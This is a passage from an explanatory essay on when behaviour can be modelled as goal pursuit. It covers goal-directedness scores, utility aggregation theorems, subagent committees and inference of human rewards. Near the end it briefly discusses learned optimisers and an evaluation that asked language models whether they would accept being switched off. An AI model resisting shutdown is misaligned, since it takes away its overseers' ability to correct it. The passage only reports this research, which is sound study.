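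The comparison depends on the observer. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. For the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead, the rule is a huge list of numbers, while the goal is only "win at Go". The goal is therefore the better description, even though that part of the program merely reacts. This sense of having a goal differs from the one in the lever experiments. It requires only that a goal gives a short and accurate prediction, whether or not anything inside the system represents winning.

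*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. It scores a policy by how much more likely the more goal-directed method is to produce it.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how well a particular goal predicts behaviour. It starts with the example of a mouse that can move left or right, with cheese equally likely to be on either side. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time.

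To test the goal of getting cheese, one needs to know what a mouse with that goal would do. A perfect mouse would always succeed, but a clumsy one might want cheese just as much. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence. When there is only one decision, the resulting predictions have the form

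probability of an action = exp(β × its expected utility), divided by the sum of the same quantity for all actions

where β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The score is then

average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

using whichever β predicts the mouse best. The second term subtracts what a random guess would have achieved. When there are several decisions, the scores add up.

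The best prediction gives this mouse an 80 percent chance of moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess, it is ln ½, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that ignored the cheese would score 0.

Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. Reversing the utility doesn't change it either, because changing the sign of β cancels the reversal. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time therefore also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure whether the result could be an accident. To distinguish this mouse from one that seeks the cheese, they suggest giving a negative score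 to any policy that does worse than chance. That amounts to assuming that an agent does not systematically work against its own goal, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

If the goal could refer to the agent's own actions, Shah's recipe would give the maximum score to any agent that never acts at random, making the score useless. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose which features of the world the goal may refer to, such as whether the mouse has cheese, and leaving out the actions. The result depends heavily on that choice. If the mouse wants to reach a warm corner but nobody has measured the corner's warmth, the mouse may seem to have no goal. A low score means only that there is no evidence for the goals considered.

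They also ran the measure on a program that had to cross a grid to reach a goal square while a wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The program scored lower as they added more random moves to its policy. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, a program that reached it perfectly also scored lower for that goal, because many other policies would have reached it too, which made success weak evidence that the program was pursuing it. But the score stayed high when they used whichever goal best fitted the program's behaviour, because the program always went to the nearest squares of the goal and a narrower goal described that very well.

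One of their theorems concerns an agent whose actions can affect some final outcome only through an intermediate one. Such an agent scores at least as highly for some goal about the intermediate outcome as for any goal about the final one. If a squirrel can survive the winter only by having nuts in store, its autumn behaviour will seem to aim at stored nuts at least as much as at survival. The score can't show that the squirrel wants nuts as a means to something else. To show that, someone has to break the connection between the two outcomes, as experimenters do when they make a pellet sickening.

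Another weakness is that the score describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. If two goals always go together in those situations, they predict the agent's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the situation might distinguish the true goal from one that merely accompanies it, but they leave this to later work.

### When prediction favours the wrong goal

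A purely predictive test can also go wrong when an agent fails at what it is trying to do. *Goal-directedness*, a forum post on explaining behaviour by goals, gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants sugar" predicts the wasp's behaviour fairly well, but "it wants to be in the trap" predicts it better. Similarly, a weak chess player who loses most of his games may seem to be trying to lose.

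The post proposes adding the agent's limits to the explanation, including how far ahead it can think, what it can observe and any false beliefs it holds. For example, if a sweet berry is worth 2 and a poisonous one −100, an animal that cannot tell them apart should avoid both when more than one in 51 is poisonous. To an onlooker who can tell them apart, the animal seems to be refusing good food for no reason.

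This is a sensible repair, but it brings back some of the freedom that the planner provided in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Almost any goal can fit the behaviour again if we assume enough limits and false beliefs, so the limits need evidence of their own. One could put an open dish of sugar water next to the trap. A wasp that wants sugar and doesn't understand traps should visit both, while a wasp that wants to be trapped should ignore the dish. To test whether the animal can see the difference between the two kinds of berry, one could reward it for choosing one kind over the other in a separate task.

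### Testing the agent that eats when full

The mice that ate dessert on a full stomach are a good case for these tests. To simplify, suppose that a mouse eats both sugar and chow when it is hungry, eats only sugar when it is full, and meets all four combinations of hunger and food equally often. MacDermott and colleagues' score gives the following results for three possible goals. The calculation assumes that every mistake is equally serious and that a mouse with the second goal cares only about sweetness.

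| Proposed goal | Situations it predicts | Score (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep energy at the right level | Right in three, wrong about sugar when full | 0.13 |
| Taste something sweet | Right about sugar, silent about chow | 0.35 |
| Keep energy at the right level, with a bonus for sweetness | Right in all four | 0.69 |

The third goal does best, and it is the one Keramati and Gutkin's palatability term describes. But an observer could have added its extra part just to cover the exception. The rule "eat if hungry or if there is sugar" also gets all four situations right, without mentioning a goal. Comparing the goal and the rule further requires situations that nobody used to choose between them.

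The lever test could help decide between the goal and the rule. If a full mouse works as hard as ever for sugar that has made it ill, and then refuses to eat it, the rule is the better explanation. Replacing the sugar with a sweetener the mouse has had time to learn about would separate the parts of the third goal, since only the taste would remain.

If the mouse is storing energy for a time of shortage, it should like fatty food at least as much as sugar, because fat contains more than twice as much energy per gram. The Cologne mice showed no opiate response to fatty food, which fits this explanation poorly, although a chemical response is only indirect evidence of what a mouse wants. A mouse storing energy should also eat more dessert when its meals have been unreliable, and less after months of regular feeding. If neither change made any difference, the storage goal would not explain what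 the mouse wants, though it might still explain why mice evolved a taste for sugar.

An experimenter could also give full mice a fixed number of presses to divide between sugar water and something else they value, such as time on a running wheel, and vary how many presses each one takes. Consistent choices would suggest that the mouse weighs dessert against other things rather than just responding to whatever is in front of it. The portions would have to be small enough that the mouse keeps wanting more of both.

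Someone could still claim that the mouse hates sugar and always picks the worst option available. That account would fit every result of these experiments, as long as its supporter could adjust it afterwards. An observer can reject it only by assuming, before the first experiment, that animals mostly approach what they want and avoid what they don't.

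## When do conflicting goals add up to one utility function?

The goal that best fitted the full mice's behaviour was the right level of energy plus a bonus for sweetness. Adding the two was an assumption, since an agent might combine two goals in some other way or not combine them at all. Economists and computer scientists have proved which conditions guarantee that a single utility function exists, and which guarantee that it is a sum with one term for each goal.

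Combining goals differs from combining the behaviour they lead to. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) illustrate this with a rat. In one situation the rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, and in another it wants the big piece and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. If the rat wanted all three pieces and averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a route.

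### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the best-known result about when preferences combine as a sum. He was writing about the preferences of people in a society, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that they can also be one individual's competing interests.

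Read that way, the theorem assumes that each part of the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, and that the agent as a whole does so too. It also assumes that whenever every part is indifferent between two gambles, the whole agent is indifferent. The agent's utility must then have the form

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the utilities of the parts, and c and the weights w are fixed numbers that stay the same in every situation.

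Two coin tosses show where the sum comes from. In one, the animal gets both food and water on heads and neither on tails. In the other, it gets only food on heads and only water on tails. Hunger has an even chance of relief in both tosses, and so does thirst, so both parts are indifferent and the whole animal must be too. That requires

V(both) + V(neither) = V(food only) + V(water only)

If we set V(neither) at zero, having both is worth exactly what food alone and water alone are worth together.

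Keramati and Gutkin's drive equation does not meet this condition. In the Euclidean version, suppose a lack of food leaves a deficit of 3 and a lack of water a deficit of 4. The total drive is then 0 if the animal gets both, 3 if it lacks only food, 4 if it lacks only water, and 5 if it lacks both. A coin toss between getting both and getting neither gives an average drive of 2.5, while a toss between getting only food and getting only water gives 3.5. The animal therefore prefers the first toss, although its chances of getting food and of getting water are the same in each. It still maximises a single quantity, so an agent can have one utility function that is not a sum of its drives.

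The condition about indifference is more convincing for people than for drives. If every member of a society is indifferent between two choices, nobody will object to either. But the choice can still matter to a body when both options satisfy each drive equally well, for instance if hunger and thirst together do damage that neither would do alone.

The theorem also does not fix the weights. They could be negative unless we add the stronger condition that the whole agent prefers an option whenever some part prefers it and no part prefers the alternative. Since each part's utilities have no natural unit, we can also double the numbers for hunger and halve its weight without changing the weighted sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount a related dispute about societies. Harsanyi claimed to have given utilitarianism a new foundation, while the economist Amartya Sen thought the theorem had little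 to do with utilitarianism. They disagreed partly because a number that summarises someone's choices between gambles need not measure how well off she is. Similarly, a large weight on thirst would describe how an animal chooses, not how much it suffers from thirst.

### Five axioms for a single reward

Harsanyi starts from parts that already have utilities, whereas Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from an agent's preferences over gambles on whole histories of experience. They prove that the reward hypothesis holds, meaning that a single reward can represent these preferences, if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

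| Axiom | What the agent's preferences must be like | An agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent | A mule that cannot compare hay with water |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | An animal that prefers berries to nuts, nuts to seeds, and seeds to berries |
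| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome never changes which it prefers | An animal that caps its average risk |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | An animal that would accept no risk of death, however small, for any amount of food |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, which depends only on that experience | An animal that wants whatever it did not eat last time |

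The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and together they guarantee a utility function over whole histories. We could then define the reward for each new experience as the amount by which it raises that utility. But an agent might have to remember its entire life to calculate this. The fifth axiom allows the reward, r, to depend only on the latest experience:

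utility of an experience and what follows = r(experience) + γ × utility of what follows

The animal that wants variety shows why the fifth axiom is needed. It prefers nuts after berries and berries after nuts. Since γ can't be negative, an earlier meal can shrink the difference in value between two later meals but can't reverse it, so no reward that depends only on the current meal can represent these preferences. If the animal's observations include its previous meal, however, the reward can favour a change.

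A theorem by Abel and other colleagues, which Abel and Ho restate, seems more damaging. In any finite environment, there is some way of sorting policies into good and bad that no reward of this simple kind can match. However, in one type of example, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a place it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out preferring one of these policies to the other because both lead to identical experiences, and it is hard to see what the agent would be preferring.

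People break these axioms in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it, so a person might have a coherent goal and still make mistakes. That is possible, but it makes the theorem hard to test on people, because an observer can always attribute violations to poor planning rather than to an incoherent goal. The theorem specifies which preferences fit a single reward, but it doesn't establish whether any given animal has such preferences.

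### A cap on risk

Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but rejects any option whose average risk is above 0.2. It can rest, forage, or toss a coin to decide between one of these and doing nothing.

| Option | Average food | Average risk | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Forage | 10 | 0.4 | No |
| Even chance of resting or doing nothing | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Even chance of foraging or doing nothing | 5 | 0.2 | Yes |

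The animal prefers resting to foraging. But when each option has an even chance of being replaced by doing nothing, it prefers the gamble that includes foraging. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce it. If resting has a higher reward than foraging, then an even chance of resting or doing nothing has a higher expected reward than an even chance of foraging or doing nothing.

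Subtracting a penalty for each unit of risk doesn't help either. If the animal can choose at random between foraging and resting, its best policy is to do each half the time, which yields 5.5 units of food at a risk of exactly 0.2, its cap. With a penalty below 22.5, foraging is always better, and the animal exceeds its cap. With a penalty above 22.5, resting is always better, and it gets only 1 unit of food. At exactly 22.5, every mixture scores the same, including foraging all the time, so the animal has no reason to choose the best policy.

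Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply this point to biological needs. Bodily variables have lethal limits, so they argue that a drive is more a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise, and that no single reward can represent an animal's goals. They concede that having many drives does not by itself rule out a single reward. A fixed formula such as Keramati and Gutkin's can combine any number of drives, and if the drives' weights depend on the circumstances, the description of the situation can include those circumstances.

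However, an animal can face a lethal limit without capping its average risk. The forager that needed 4 units of food by dusk could assign a score of 1 to surviving the night and 0 to dying. Maximising its expected score then means maximising its chance of survival, which satisfies independence. The reversal in the table arises only because the animal ignores all risk below the cap. An animal with a true cap would give up no food to cut its risk from 0.15 to 0.05. If real animals give up food for safety at such levels of risk, they are weighing risk against food, and Hamidi and Deacon's example does not describe them.

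Hamidi and Deacon make two further, weaker arguments. The first is that evolution violates completeness because there is no ranking of grass against grasshoppers. But completeness concerns how one agent ranks its own prospects, and no agent has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper. The second cites the success of Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents. But those agents summed their action values, so their success is evidence for learning about needs separately, not for having goals that can't be summed.

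### Drives with different time horizons

An animal's drives may also discount later rewards at different rates. Suppose one drive multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, and another by 0.5. Each drive on its own is consistent over time. If we add them with equal weight, a reward that satisfies both has the following values.

| | Now | 1 step away | 2 steps away | 3 steps away |
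|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient drive | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Impatient drive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Sum as a share of the previous step | | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The joint agent discounts a reward by 30 percent for the first step of delay but by only about 19 percent for the third, so it is less patient about the next step than about later ones. It prefers 13 units three steps from now to 10 units two steps from now, scoring them about 11.1 and 10.6. Two steps later, when the 10 units are available immediately, it takes them, because they now score 20 and the 13 units score 18.2. Hyperbolic discounting causes the same kind of reversal, so a person who keeps breaking her resolutions might simply have two consistent drives with different horizons.

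To show how much harm this can do, Pitis uses the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent chooses to play once and then work for ever. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

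Pitis proves that no way of combining the drives can both meet Harsanyi's conditions and rule out such reversals, if the drives may have any discount factors and each has some weight. Intuitively, when the impatient drive is indifferent between two futures, only the patient drive affects the choice, so the whole agent must discount at the patient drive's rate. By the same reasoning, it must discount at the impatient drive's rate when the patient drive is indifferent. It can do both only if the two rates are equal.

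The agent can avoid this problem by remembering how long ago it made its plan. At every step, it multiplies each drive's weight by that drive's discount factor. After one round of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, while playing once more before working scores 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs to store only one extra number for each drive.

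But this solution makes the agent's whole life depend on its preferences at the first moment, and its later preferences may matter too. Pitis therefore proposes letting the old weights shrink over time. In his example, an agent gradually comes to value occasional play. If it ignores its past plans, it plays for the first five steps, which is worth 2.635 from its starting point of view. If it gives them a fairly high weight, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.2. The argument concerns how an agent ought to combine its drives, and Pitis does not claim that people keep such weights in their heads.

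### Subagents that can block a change

An agent might also refuse to weigh its goals against each other. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a committee that must agree unanimously before it trades one pizza for another. One of its two members cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But they won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, because the member who would lose their favourite topping blocks the trade.

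The committee never trades in circles and never gives anything up for nothing. But its preferences are incomplete, because it doesn't prefer pepperoni or mushroom to the other and doesn't consider them exactly equal either. The topping it ends up with depends on which one somebody offers it first.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains how to tell a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. Suppose a person can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she has a gap in her preferences.

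Wentworth shows that a committee with enough members can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. He compares such committees to financial markets, where each trade changes the traders' shares of the total wealth, so the market's later behaviour depends on its past. The result shows only that a committee could represent an agent, but Wentworth also hypothesises that people's behaviour approximates a committee's choices. His main reason is that human choices depend heavily on what came before. This is weak evidence, since habits and the trouble of switching have the same effect.

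### Money pumps and the pressure towards coherence

One can argue that agents ought to have a single utility function, that they will tend to develop one, or that they already have one. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first claim, using money-pump arguments. Suppose an animal prefers berries to nuts, nuts to seeds, and seeds to berries, and will press a lever once to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with nuts, it will swap them for berries, the berries for seeds, and the seeds for nuts, so it will have wasted three presses to get back what it started with.

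Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that the four standard axioms are requirements of rationality, though he considers his case for continuity weaker than the others. Completeness is the axiom that matters for the pizza committee. The person who can't compare the egg with the album might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. She would then be a dollar poorer, even though her preferences didn't rule out either swap.

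Thornley replies that nothing in the agent's preferences compelled her to make the swaps either. She can follow the rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After she gives up the egg and the dollar, this rule requires her to keep the album. She never has to act against a preference, because she did not prefer the egg alone to the album. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

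This rule applies only after someone has turned down something better than the egg. If she hasn't, and somebody offers her the egg or the album, she can take either. Her choices therefore don't fit a preference for the album over the egg, or any other fixed ranking of the two.

Thornley also points out that writers on AI safety tend to use money pumps differently, to predict that advanced AI systems will have utility functions. Even if rationality required complete preferences, these writers would still need to argue that such systems will be rational in this sense. Katja Grace offers something like that argument in the AI Impacts essay that introduced the twitching creature. She thinks agents face pressure to become more coherent, because an agent that notices its inconsistencies may correct them, its makers may correct them, or more coherent competitors may displace it.

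In her example, an automated assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for no more than she was getting for $5. If the assistant wants to save her money, it has a reason to change, even though an onlooker could invent a goal that fits its choices, such as making this exact series of purchases.

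Grace also imagines a couple in each of two parked cars. One couple are happy where they are. The other couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not affect a creature that has nothing like preferences.

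### Would subagents sign a contract?

Like the couple who can't agree on an outing, the pizza committee's members might gain from a deal. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that they would, and that the deal would turn the committee into a single utility maximiser. Its example is two friends, John and David, who share one pizza and can each block a trade. Wentworth credits the argument to a colleague, Nate, who persuaded him that his earlier essay was wrong.

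| Topping | Value to John | Value to David | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

John blocks any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, somebody will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, somebody will offer them pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they have, which gives John an average of 1.5 and David an average of 2. If both agree in advance not to use their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

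The deal needs adjusting if they are more likely to start with anchovy. If they start with it three times in four, lifting both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by leaving part of the contract to chance. If David gives up his veto only one time in three, they have anchovy as often as before, and a quarter of the time they have pepperoni instead of mushroom. Each friend then gains 0.25.

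Such deals remain possible as long as the committee prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. Once no deals remain, the committee's preferences fit a utility function. In the first version of the example, the friends end up ranking the toppings sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, plain. This matches the order of the sums in the table, though a different bargain could have led to a different ranking.

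Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is about what committees will tend to become, and it requires that the friends can make binding promises and agree about which offers are likely to come. The argument also assumes, rather oddly, that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that it could still suit an agent whose preferences evolution or a designer had shaped in advance.

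In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies that an agent can avoid the waste without completing its preferences if it chooses between whole plans. His rule is to pick any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan clearly beat at an earlier point. He proves that an agent that follows this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed. In the pizza example, the plan "accept either trade" is better for both friends than "refuse both", so an agent made up of the two could adopt it without deciding how mushroom compares with anchovy.

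Petersen also considers the worry that such an agent will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. The mule picks one arbitrarily, and once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat. But that doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off for the water. Petersen also proves that an agent never comes to rank all its options, even when it doesn't foresee the choices it will face.

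Petersen's mule may go for water the next day in exactly the same situation, whereas a mule that had signed Wentworth and Lorell's contract would keep to a fixed ranking. We could observe this difference even if, as a sceptic could argue, Petersen's mule merely settles its preferences at the start of the walk instead of during it. Petersen's proof therefore refutes the claim that avoiding waste requires a utility function. It does not show that evolution or training will produce agents like his, and an agent that is bad at planning might find a fixed ranking easier to use.

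Uncertainty can settle some choices that an agent with incomplete preferences could not otherwise make. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two closed boxes holds hay and which holds water, and a slice of apple was then put on the left-hand box. The mule has no preference between hay and water, and adding the apple to either one doesn't change that. So however the coin fell, the mule has no preference between the left-hand box with the apple and the right-hand box. But both boxes offer the same chances of hay and water, and only the left-hand one comes with apple. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle by which the mule ought to take the left-hand box. This is reasonable, since every way of weighing hay against water would recommend that choice. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents another puzzle about choosing under uncertainty with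 several kinds of value, and asks whether it shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

### Bargaining instead of adding

Wentworth and Lorell note that under their contract, the members still have to bargain over which of the possible rankings to adopt. Suppose an agent has an hour to divide between eating and drinking. A full hour of eating is worth 10 to its hunger drive, a full hour of drinking is worth 4 to its thirst drive, and shorter times are worth proportionally less. If the agent adds the two values, it eats for the whole hour. Multiplying the thirst values by ten would make it drink for the whole hour instead.

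In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargains that avoids this problem. Each side counts its gain over what it would get without an agreement, and the two choose the option with the highest product of the gains. If no agreement means no food and no water, splitting the hour in half gives 5 × 2, or 10. Drinking for a quarter of the hour gives 7.5 × 1, or 7.5. Multiplying thirst's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, so an even split is still best.

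An agent that bargained this way each time would not be maximising an expected utility. Suppose it could toss a coin to decide whether to eat or drink for the whole hour. The expected values are 5 for hunger and 2 for thirst, so the toss is as good as the even split. But either result of the toss has a product of zero. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a gamble can never be better than all of its possible results, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

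The result of a single bargain between hunger and thirst can still look like the result of maximising a weighted sum. If eating and drinking become less valuable as each need is met, some pair of weights will usually give the same division between them as the bargain did. An observer who saw only that division could not tell which process had produced it. The difference would show up if the available options changed, or if the outcome of failing to agree changed, and the new bargain implied different weights.

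Adding utilities has a further problem when subagents can describe their own stakes, because each would gain by exaggerating. Richard Ngo's 2025 proposal, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents and looks for decision rules that give them no reason to misreport what they want. Nash's rule removes the benefit of inflating all one's numbers, but a subagent could still gain by misreporting how quickly its appetite fades. Coalitional agency is meant for understanding and designing agents, and we would need separate evidence that an animal's drives can exaggerate at all.

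Bargaining also allows deals between parts with different beliefs, a case Harsanyi's theorem does not cover. Suppose hunger puts the chance of rain at 80 percent and thirst puts it at 20 percent. They agree that hunger gets the afternoon if it rains and thirst gets it if it stays dry. Each expects to get the afternoon four times out of five, so both prefer this to taking turns. But if it rains half the time, neither gains anything over taking turns. Pitis similarly criticises a bargaining scheme by Desai and colleagues because it serves people badly when the agent deciding for them knows more than they do. He suggests first trying to bring the beliefs into agreement. That should be easier for the parts of one animal than for two people, if the parts can share what they know.

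### Looking for a committee in a real animal

None of these arguments shows what a particular animal is like. Suppose a rat refuses to exchange food for water and also refuses to exchange water for food. Its drives might work like a committee whose members can each veto a trade, but a rat with an ordinary utility function would behave the same way if it liked food and water about equally and disliked the effort of switching.

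An experimenter could first offer slightly more water. If the rat now switches, it was close to indifferent. If it doesn't, she could offer it slightly better food in exchange for the food it has. A rat that dislikes switching should refuse this too, if the improvement is equally small. A rat governed by a committee of drives should accept at once, because the new food is better for its hunger and no worse for its thirst. She would have to judge whether the improvements in food and water are equally small, for example by measuring how many extra lever presses the rat makes for each when it has nothing to give up.

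## What follows for modelling AI systems as pursuing goals?

An experimenter can interpret a rat's refusal to exchange food for water only by assuming something about how the rat turns its preferences into choices. Engineers face the same problem when they build machines that infer what a person wants from her behaviour, when they try to identify an AI system's goals, and when they try to predict what a system will do if they give it several needs of its own.

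### Learning what a biased person wants

Most methods for inferring a person's reward function from her behaviour assume that she is rational apart from random mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when she has systematic biases instead. They used simulated people because, to check the inferred rewards of real people, the experimenters would have to infer the true rewards themselves and might make the same mistakes.

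Each simulated person planned with a standard equation, in which the value of a situation is the best available combination of reward now and discounted value later. Chan and colleagues created biases by changing one part of this equation at a time. Some simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, some thought they could control random events, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

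The main test used 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations gave rewards, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The machine used up to 30 observed steps from each starting point to calculate the probability of each reward function.

When the machine had an accurate model of the person's bias, it could often learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. At certain strengths, every bias tested had this effect except one modelled on people's stronger response to losses than to gains. Many biases made learning harder when they were extreme.

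A rational person always takes the better option, so her choice doesn't reveal how much better it is. She picks option A every time, whether it is worth 1 more than option B or 3 more. But a person who makes mistakes according to the exponential formula that MacDermott and colleagues used for their mouse, with β at 1, picks A about 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 more and about 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3 more. We can therefore infer how strong her preference is from how often she picks B.

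Chan and colleagues use simulated drivers joining a line of cars to illustrate another reason short-sightedness can be informative. With four possible reward functions, a machine that learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386 (lower is better).

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss after watching |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The drivers who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. Among those who planned only a short way ahead, the ones who cared enough about speed drove off the road to overtake the car in front, and the rest merged.

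The machine did very badly when it treated a biased person as rational with random mistakes, and in some cases it would have done better not to watch the person at all. For example, a woman prefers a distant restaurant but never thinks past the next corner, so she always eats at the nearby one. A robot starts out with no idea which she prefers, and assumes that she goes to her favourite nine times out of ten. After one lunch, it puts the probability that she prefers the distant restaurant at 10 percent, and after three lunches at about 1 in 730. If it had never watched her, it would still be at 50 percent. Each lunch makes its estimate worse because it counts the lunch as evidence that she prefers the nearby restaurant.

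In many cases, the machine did much better than under the usual assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias in a person, even at the wrong strength. Modelling a person as short-sighted also helped, even with the wrong equation for her short-sightedness.

However, the machine in these experiments was given the person's biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards shows cannot be learned from behaviour alone. Chan and colleagues measured how valuable it is to know these biases, not how to discover them. They note that an earlier method by Rohin Shah and others, which tried to learn biases from data, gained very little. They also suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. That might work well, but the person would then be communicating with the robot, and her ordinary behaviour would still need interpreting.

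An AI system that modelled a smoker as rational would infer that she wants the cigarettes more than she wants to avoid the harm, and might keep her supplied. It might instead offer to lock the packet away if its model included the fact that her preferences reverse as the next cigarette gets closer.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

Chan and colleagues' simulated people had a reward function for the machine to find, but an AI system may not have one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguished the objective a system actually uses to choose its actions from the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour. Everything, even a bottle cap, has an objective in the second sense.

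When an AI system does something its users did not want, the cause might be a wrong goal or the lack of any steady goal. A program asked to book the earliest flight may be pursuing the wrong goal if it books the cheapest one every time. If it books a different wrong flight each time, it may have no steady goal, and asking again may well fix the problem.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in language models is of each kind. (A language model is a program trained to predict text, and developers often train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.) They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

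error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

One of their tasks was to fix bugs in real software, where automatic tests check each fix. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. For a single test, the calculation gives these results.

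| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

On this measure, a model's error-incoherence on one test is the share of its attempts that pass. This is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass after the model has failed the test. So a model that nearly always passes has a very high error-incoherence on that test, and a model that always fails has none.

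Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the Qwen3 model. The tasks included 500 software repairs, difficult science questions, general knowledge questions and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task. On the science questions, they let the three commercial models give a probability for each answer, so that the models could express uncertainty instead of guessing.

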